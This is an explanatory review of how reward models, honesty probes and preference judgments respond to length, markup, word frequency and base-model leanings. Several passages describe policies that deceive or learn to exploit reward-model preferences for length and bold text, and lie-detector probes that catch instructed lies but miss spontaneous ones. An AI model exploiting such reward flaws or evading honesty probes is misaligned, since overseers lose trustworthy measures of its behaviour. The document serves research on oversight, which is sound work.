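# Length, Formatting, Word Frequency and Order Effects in Reward Models, Honesty Probes and Preference Judgments

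## How can a surface feature pass for a value?

Large language models write advice, explanations and summaries for which there is no answer key, so developers need other ways to measure whether a text is good, honest or liked by its readers. They mostly use three instruments. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text, to estimate some property, such as whether the model is lying. A preference judgment is a choice between two responses to the same prompt, made by a person or by an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to compare or grade texts.

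Reward models, honesty probes and preference judgments can all respond to a feature that merely accompanies the quality they are meant to measure. For instance, complete answers tend to be long, so an instrument that tracks length instead of completeness will give sensible results while the two go together. Length is a surface feature, meaning a property of a text's presentation that can change while the content stays the same. Other surface features are markup, word frequency and the position of a response in a pair.

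Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses both preference judgments and reward models. Developers collect preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. They train a reward model on the pairs, then train the policy, the model that will talk to users, to produce responses with high scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk et al., 2025) describes the reward model as a scalable proxy for human preference: it can score responses that no person has read. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2025) lists two further uses, evaluation and best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Honesty probes are oversight tools meant to detect deceptive responses whose wording doesn't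 reveal the deception.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) combines all the instruments in one pipeline. Responses that the probe flags go to an expensive labeller who favours the truth, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who favours lies that the probe has missed (the researchers simulated both). The labels train a reward model, the reward model trains the policy, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges how often the finished policy deceives. An error at any stage carries into the next. The measured deception rate also depends on the judge's prompt. On the same 200 responses from one small model, one prompt gave a rate of 23.5 per cent and a stricter prompt gave 30.0 per cent. In the 27 cases where the verdicts differed, a human annotator agreed with the stricter prompt 15 times and with the other 10 times.

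The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that human annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that links choices to scores in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

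The function σ turns a score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until this sum over all pairs is as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

A pair of responses adds almost nothing to the training loss when the reward model already scores the preferred response far above the other, and a lot when it ranks them in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, called its base model, with one added layer that maps the final internal state to a number.

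In a hypothetical reward model, a correct answer earns 1.0, every extra 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) earn 0.5, and nothing else affects the score. If a wrong answer is 300 tokens longer than a correct one, it earns 1.5 for the extra length, against 1.0 for correctness, so the correct answer scores 0.5 lower. The formula then predicts that labellers would choose the correct answer with probability σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. The probability would be 0.73 if the answers were equally long, and 0.5 if the wrong one were 200 tokens longer. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it would always choose the wrong answer over the correct one.

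### What preference pairs leave open

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 7 to the score of every response to one prompt and 20 to the score of every response to another changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state the general result in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data determine rewards only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores for two kinds of text are comparable only if the training comparisons connect them. Developers can set the zero point by convention. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the average near zero. This penalty selects one of many equivalent scorings but adds no information about quality.

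The free offset does no harm in training, but it can mislead anyone who measures length bias. Suppose essay prompts carry an offset of +3 and also draw long responses. A regression of score on length across all prompts will then show a steep slope, even if length makes no difference between two responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a shift that depends only on the prompt changes the regression coefficient but not the optimal policy. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this error because the offset cancels.

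Features that correlate with quality are a harder problem, because there the ambiguity does change behaviour. In a version of the invented example, every training pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, the correct answer is always 200 tokens longer, and labellers choose it 88 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when the correct answer scores 2.0 higher. But if correctness adds *a* to the score and each 100 tokens add *b*, any values with *a* + 2*b* = 2 produce that difference.

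| Points for correctness | Points per 100 tokens | P(correct answer wins), training pairs | P(correct answer wins) against a wrong answer 300 tokens longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The three reward models have the same training loss and the same accuracy on any new data of the same kind, so more such pairs would not help to choose between them. The labellers may care only about correctness; the length term comes from which responses they happened to see.

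Such perfect ties are rare in practice, but strong correlations are common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. Complete answers often need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are scarce in the data. They also tested the effect of correlation using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rates responses from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and on instruction following. They generated preference labels from a known rule (one quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction following) and built training sets in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.9. They then tested the resulting reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. With uncorrelated training data, accuracy was 69.3 per cent on familiar data and 64.5 per cent on the reversed data. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6 and 57.8 per cent. The gap doubled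 from about 5 points to about 10, while accuracy on familiar data, which a developer would normally check, fell by less than 2 points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, well inside the range where the damage shows. Both features helped determine the labels, so the experiment demonstrates the statistical difficulty but is not evidence about length itself.

A reward model that picks up length or markup in this way is still doing its training task. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) stress in *Patterning in Practice* that surface cues do predict the chosen response in their preference data, so a model that exploits them lowers its loss legitimately. More data of the same kind can strengthen the habit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that on simulated robot tasks, standard methods improved only marginally with more preference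 queries and soon reached a ceiling. It attributes the ceiling to growing reliance on spurious features, which predict the label but have no bearing on the quality being judged.

Bradley-Terry scores can fit preference labels exactly even when the labels are biased. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such an exact fit exists if and only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A labeller who consistently favours familiar formats meets this condition, because the bias adds a fixed bonus to each response's score. The worse of two responses then scores higher whenever its advantage in bonus outweighs its disadvantage in quality. A good fit therefore shows that the choices are consistent with one another, but doesn't show that they follow quality.

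### The same ambiguity in a probe

A linear probe for lying computes

P(lie) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is an activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights, w · h is the sum of the products of their entries, and b is a constant. Hollinsworth and colleagues take h from the middle layer of the network, at the last token of the response's content. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest response. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is inverted.

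To fit w, researchers need labeled examples, and the easy way to obtain lies is to ask for them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common design in which the same factual statement follows a system prompt that demands either honesty or dishonesty, and the probe learns to predict which prompt was used. The design leaves out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe cannot use whether the finished statement is true. Because the response text is identical in both classes, its length and wording cannot reveal the label, but the instruction is then the only difference between the classes.

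Let y be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest response, and let i be 1 where the prompt contains an instruction to lie and 0 otherwise. If y equals i in every training example, then predicting y and predicting i have the same loss, and the same w and b minimise both. The fitted probe could therefore be called a lie detector or an instruction detector. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. Distinguishing the two requires examples in which a model lies without being asked, or is told to lie and tells the truth. Held-out examples from the same source don't provide these. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that several earlier probes were trained on data in which the system prompt predicts the label. The probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues caught nearly all instructed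 lies but missed most spontaneous ones.

Aliasing also changes what a very low AUROC means. Jayabahu studies a game with two possible answers, where the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same in training and opposite at test time. A probe's AUROCs for the two labels must therefore add up to one at test time. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, so it still ranks the cases well, but by the prescribed answer instead of truth.

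### Correlation, effect and legitimacy

"This reward model has a length bias" can mean that longer responses score higher on average, that lengthening a response raises its score, or that length should not affect the score. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

Averaging the observed scores of long and short responses, or fitting a regression to them, can establish only that length and score are correlated. Reber and colleagues describe an evaluation set in which the very negative responses also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing average scores on that set can show a large "effect" of sentiment even when the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment. The table above has the same problem. Under the weights 2.0 and 0, the long responses in the training pairs score 2.0 higher on average, but adding tokens to any of them would not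 change its score.

Showing that a feature has an effect requires an intervention that compares two versions of a response differing only in that feature. Reber and colleagues define the target as the average treatment effect, the mean of r(x, response with the feature) − r(x, same response without it). Regression with controls is a weaker substitute. Lamparth and colleagues note that a coefficient estimated from observed data summarizes associations, and that interpreting it as a direct effect requires assumptions that preference data do not warrant. Rescoring edited responses measures the feature's effect only on the reward model, so measuring its effect on people requires showing them the edited pairs.

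Neither kind of evidence can show that a feature should not count, because that depends on the standard the score is supposed to meet. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the factors in a response into those that determine the true reward and those that do not, puts length in the second group, and aims to make the reward model ignore it. That classification of length is an assumption made before looking at any data. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. This could in principle be tested, but the test needs the true reward or a substitute, such as verified answers or an explicit rubric. They expect length to count as relevant under this definition in many datasets, because some long answers are better for saying more.

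Whether a preference for shorter text is a bias can also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best degree of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing, so a reward model may be right to score the shorter of two summaries higher, but may be biased if it does the same with two stories.

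## How much do length and formatting move reward scores?

Early RLHF runs made language models wordier. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the measured improvement came from the extra length. They used three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions; Stack, where upvotes on technical questions served as labels; and RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made labels. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then trained a policy against it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

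They then sorted the responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores inside each bin. Gains within a bin show that responses of similar length scored higher after training. These gains made up 2 per cent of the total on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the short old responses and the long new ones shared few bins. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the lengths closer together, and the WebGPT share was 15 per cent. Most of the WebGPT gain still came from longer responses. Stack responses were already close to the length limit, so they had less to gain from added length.

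In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of prompted language models preferred the resulting policy to the original model 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59 and 58 per cent on Stack, and 64 and 63 per cent on RLCD. It would be wrong to conclude that the panel simply liked long answers. Taking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model gave longer text than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Training on length evidently changed something else too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. But the learned reward models did hardly better than a formula that counts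 tokens.

The preference labels favoured longer responses only mildly. The longer response won 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the correlation was strongest for WebGPT, where the labels favoured length least. This may be because, in the training records, the reward models' predictions were close to even on most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

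When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked better on Stack. Accuracy dropped from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but the policy trained with the balanced reward model beat the standard one in 57 per cent of comparisons, with responses of 148 tokens instead of 257. The reward model evidently learned something besides length from Stack's technical answers.

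### Bold, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended the question to formatting. They took responses containing a pattern such as bold text, removed only that pattern, and had each model compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win. A model with no preference for either version would be at 50%.

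| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| OffsetBias-RM (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every kind of formatting tested, but the three reward models favoured only some. All three preferred bold, while FsfairX gave the response with emojis a lower score in most pairs. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of a response separately, showed no preference for or against lists but chose the bold version 98 per cent of the time. "Format bias" therefore covers several effects, some of them negative.

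These percentages count how often a feature wins, which can differ greatly from how much it adds to the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which FsfairX scored two answers about why leaves change colour. A long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" scored −3.0312, and a short, correct answer scored −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 0.0156 gives the wrong answer a 50.4 per cent chance of being preferred, which is practically a tie, but best-of-N sampling would still pick the wrong answer.

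Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs after deleting every example with bold text, and it favoured bold in 57.5 per cent of test pairs. Adding pairs in which a bold response always beat an otherwise identical plain one raised this to 88 per cent when the added pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent. Such pairs probably have a large effect because the two responses differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by learning to favour it.

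Policies trained against these reward models also came to use more bold text and lists, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score, because it could then find and repeat whatever scored well.

### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the advantage of long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this had worked. The oldest is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are an AllenAI model and three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that share a training pipeline but have different base models.

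The test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They also prompted the model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer. The concise correct solutions average 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

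The reward model compares the concise and verbose versions of a correct solution with the same incorrect one. If padding does not affect the score, both versions should win equally often, though their win rate may be low with a weak reward model and high with a strong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins (%) | Verbose correct solution wins (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
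| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa favors longer solutions. It cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it is the most accurate of the five models when the correct solution is longer, so a test using only such pairs would rank it first.

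The newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution to the concise correct one in about 19 per cent of comparisons, and to the verbose correct one in about 44 per cent. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated training data, which is plausible, but they did not train matched models with and without the curation. The base model also matters, since the three Skywork models share a pipeline but have gaps ranging from 7.5 to 13.9 points.

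The rewriting model could have introduced mistakes into the longer solutions that justify their lower scores, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with length from the activations of AllenAI-Llama-8B, its accuracy on verbose solutions rose to 75.5 per cent, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed.

### Why the same models still show a positive correlation

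Fein and colleagues also measured length effects on RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. They pooled the chosen and rejected responses to all prompts and computed the rank correlation between length and score, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.611 for DeBERTa and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, with the other three models in between. It was positive even for the four models that penalised verbose mathematics solutions.

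As in the earlier example of essay prompts, pooling responses across prompts can produce this result on its own, and can even hide a preference for shorter responses. Suppose one prompt has responses of 50 and 100 tokens, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and another has responses of 400 and 500 tokens, with scores of 4.0 and 3.6. The shorter response scores higher on both prompts, yet the rank correlation between length and score across all four responses is 0.6.

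Quality can also add to a pooled correlation between length and reward if the better responses in a benchmark tend to be longer. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns and found some that correlate with its labels, but didn't test whether reward models exploit them. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, which would fit with extra words adding less and less information.

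Fein and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results. They used 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and to each of 807 GSM8K problems.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
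| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |

The first column uses ranks and the other two use raw values, so the sizes of the correlations are not strictly comparable. The AlpacaEval responses alone allow a fairer comparison. Across the five models, the absolute correlation averaged 0.316 when Fein and colleagues pooled responses from all prompts, and 0.10 when they computed it within each prompt. Only the within-prompt figure matters for best-of-N sampling, because the candidates all answer the same prompt.

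Within-prompt correlations also give a rough measure of progress. Singhal and colleagues found values between 0.55 and 0.72 in 2023, while the largest for a newer model in this table is 0.134. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the prompts and the models that wrote the responses differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Although the GSM8K values are near zero, the same four models lost between 7.5 and 25 points on verbose solutions in the triplet test, probably because the two tests cover different ranges of length. The 64 attempts are a small model's ordinary solutions, whereas the verbose solutions are padded to nearly three times the normal length. A reward model's scores can be unaffected by ordinary variation in length and still fall when solutions are heavily padded.

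### Paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks

Length bias has shrunk or reversed in newer reward models, but a preference for formatting seems to have lasted better. Shinoda and colleagues measure length in characters and count three formatting features: blank-line paragraph breaks, the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, and exclamation marks. They study the reward models FsfairX, GRM (2 billion parameters) and INF (70 billion).

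They first split the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by whether the better response had more or less of a feature. FsfairX was right in 93.2 per cent of pairs when the better response had more paragraph breaks and in 75.6 per cent when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8 and 71.1 per cent. The two groups contain different questions, so harder questions could explain part of each drop. But GRM's accuracy on the same groups fell by only 2 points for paragraph breaks and 9 for exclamation marks, so question difficulty alone cannot explain FsfairX's larger drops. The results for bold text are too erratic to use. When the better response had less bold, the three models scored 66.67, 66.67 and 100 per cent, which suggests that the group contained only a few pairs.

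The second measurement is closer to how developers use reward models. Each model chose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table shows how often the best response had more of a feature than the worst, excluding ties. If a feature had no association with the model's choices, the figure would be 50 per cent.

| Reward model | Longer (%) | More paragraph breaks (%) | More exclamation marks (%) | More bold (%) |
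|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 54.9 | 55.9 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| FsfairX | 63.2 | 57.4 | 52.0 | 67.1 |
| INF (70B) | 50.8 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 66.8 |

INF was almost perfectly neutral on length, but the response it scored highest had more bold text two times out of three. These are only correlations, as good responses may use more bold. People's choices show a similar association. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on a French chatbot comparison site and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 19 per cent higher odds of winning.

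FsfairX appears in both the correlational and the controlled studies, so their results can be compared. Both show a preference for bold text. FsfairX tends to choose responses with more bold, and it also prefers the bold version of an otherwise identical response. The results differ for exclamation marks. The responses it chooses have more of them 52 per cent of the time, which looks like indifference, but the version with exclamation marks won in only 28.5 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' controlled pairs. Perhaps responses with exclamation marks are often better in other ways, which offsets the penalty.

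In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the controlled comparison to markup. Their format gap is the score of a Markdown response minus the score of its plain version, which a language model made by writing the Markdown response and then deleting only the markup. The gap measures both the direction and the size of the effect, but it is in the reward model's own points, and scales vary enormously between models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that chosen responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.68 points with Skywork-Qwen-8B, 2.81 with AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.005 with DeBERTa. A format gap of half a point would be trivial for the first model, noticeable for the second and overwhelming for the third. Comparing models therefore requires dividing the gap by a typical score difference, or counting how often the feature reverses a correct ranking. *Patterning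 in Practice* describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that takes the second approach. On it, Shinoda and colleagues found that INF's accuracy fell from 92.8 per cent when style favoured the correct response to 52.4 per cent when it favoured the wrong one.

### The limits of mathematics questions

Mathematics is convenient for testing length bias because a solution can be longer or shorter and still be correct. Longer travel advice or a longer essay usually contains more content, and there is no answer key to settle whether that content is worth having. Fein and colleagues required only that verbosity not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, not that reward models ignore length altogether. Even in mathematics, a struggling pupil might prefer the 477-word solution, so a reward model that favours it over the concise one is not necessarily biased.

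The triplets also lack a verbose incorrect solution, so it is unclear whether the newer models penalise padding in general or are worse at recognising a correct answer in a long text. A general penalty would also lower the scores of long incorrect solutions, so padding both solutions would put neither at a disadvantage. If the models are worse at recognising correct answers in long texts, accuracy would stay low even when both solutions were long.

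Length effects measured on mathematics problems do not carry over reliably to other tasks. For three of the five reward models, the correlation between length and score changed sign between the two within-prompt tests. AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Qwen-8B did the reverse. Most of these correlations are small, but a correction fitted to mathematics solutions could still push the scores of open-ended answers the wrong way. Fein and colleagues fitted a new length correction for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from GSM8K.

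## Do common words, familiar styles and answer order raise rewards?

Padding a response or removing its markup can leave the content mostly unchanged, but changing the words usually changes the content too. This makes it harder to tell whether a reward model is responding to a word or to its meaning. To study this problem, Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a single-token answer, a method called exhaustive token search. The reward models were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. The tokens include word fragments, code and emojis as well as whole words.

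The rankings differ even between two reward models from the same developer. GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked "freedom" above "love", and its lowest scores went mostly to code fragments. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected responses in the training data, especially data meant to teach harmlessness. The words would then be spurious features, but the researchers did not trace the scores to particular training pairs.

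### Word frequency

Christian and colleagues then tested whether common English words score higher than rare ones. For each reward model, they regressed score on the logarithm of word frequency, using three prompts that asked for the "greatest", "best" or "worst" thing ever. They repeated the regression controlling for sentiment, using lists of words that experts had rated as positive or negative. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a significant positive slope for frequency.

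| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | With sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The control matters because positive words tend to be more common in English. Suppose the score follows

score = a + b · frequency + c · sentiment,

and sentiment rises with frequency at a rate k. A regression that leaves sentiment out will then estimate the frequency slope as b + ck instead of b. Positive words score well as answers to "best", so c is positive and the estimate is too high. For "worst", c is negative and the estimate is too low. The counts in the table move in just these directions.

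Most of the apparent frequency effect for "best" therefore seems to come from sentiment. A frequency effect remains in most models for "worst" and in half of them for "greatest". This is much less than the general overvaluation of common words that the paper's abstract describes. The counts are also a crude measure, since they show how many slopes passed a significance threshold, not how steep the slopes were. "Best" and "greatest" produced very similar scores, yet their controlled counts are 2 and 5.

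Answer quality is another possible confounder besides sentiment, because common words may make better answers. For example, "war" is both a common word and a sensible reply to a question about the worst thing ever. A cleaner test would compare synonyms that differ in frequency. A reward model can also score a rare word highly. Near the top of GRM-Gemma2-2B's list was "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

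Christian and colleagues suggest that any remaining frequency effect comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict text. The labels are another possible source. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data favour familiar text, which is called typicality bias. A reward model could learn this bias from its training pairs, regardless of its base model.

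### "Love" and "freedom"

There is much better evidence that the base model influences which words score highly. In the 2025 study, the choice of base model alone accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. Most of that disappeared once the regression included the models' RewardBench rankings. But three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all the Llama-based ones ranked lower, so the regression could hardly separate base model from ranking.

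In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models again, this time comparing words related to agency and communion. Psychologists use "agency" for individual goals (success, freedom, ability) and "communion" for relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers took nouns for each from a validated dictionary and had the models score them as answers to 54 slightly different prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

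Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the "worst" prompts. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

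The same split appears in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 of the nouns by the log probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and the pattern reversed for "worst". This held for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so the difference predates any preference training.

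They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. When developers train a policy on a reward r and penalise it for drifting from its starting point, the ideal result is

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, β sets the weight of the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

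r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π_new(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + c(x).

The paper prints β in place of 1/β, which changes the scale but not the ranking. c(x) is the same per-prompt offset that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second. If Gemma is the first and Llama the second, an answer scores highly when Llama gives it more probability than Gemma does.

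The raw ratio is unusable in practice, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for the starting model and q for the result:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores about 0.35. One that rises from a trillionth to a billionth increases by a much larger factor but scores almost nothing. To check the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten ranked at the top of the list by this score.

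For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", at 0.50. The double asterisk that marks bold text scored lowest, at −0.51, so the largest difference on Gemma's side was in formatting. "Love" was second lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, but this may only be because larger models concentrate more probability on one answer and the weighting makes the score depend mostly on the most likely tokens.

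### How much preference data it takes

Publicly released reward models differ in training data and method as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues isolated the base model's effect by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the agency and communion gaps between the two models were widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking before they closed.

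They also trained on subsets of a second dataset, Unified Feedback, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The number of pairs mattered more than the choice of dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. Every run went through its data twice, so more pairs also meant more training steps. Extra steps alone probably wouldn't bring the models together, because the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing with most of the training left.

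The figure of 100,000 does not hold in other setups. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained at the largest data size. The GRM reward models, which another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still show a large gap between their Llama and Gemma versions. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which might also preserve its leanings, but nobody has tested that separately.

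### Values or traces of text?

Christian and colleagues describe these differences as values. A more modest description is that the reward model retains some of the base model's next-word probabilities. The reversal on "worst" prompts is compatible with both descriptions. It rules out overall word frequency as the explanation, because that would raise the score of "freedom" under both prompts. But the probability of a word *as an answer to that question* could still explain the reversal, because the base models' log probabilities also reverse, as they should given that people write different answers to the two questions.

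Some of the same study's other results seem to reflect patterns in text more than values. Using a dictionary of moral terms, the study found that Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked loyalty and sanctity words lower. These three differences had the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. If they reflected values, a model that ranked authority words higher among the best things should rank them lower among the worst.

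Either way, the scores partly reflect something other than the preference labels. Ordinary preference data probably include very few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so many different scorings of "love" and "freedom" would fit the pairs equally well, and the reward model's starting point largely determines which one it learns. Replacing "love" with "freedom" changes the content of the answer, so this isn't strictly a surface effect, but it is a similar problem for a developer who wants the score to reflect the labellers' preferences.

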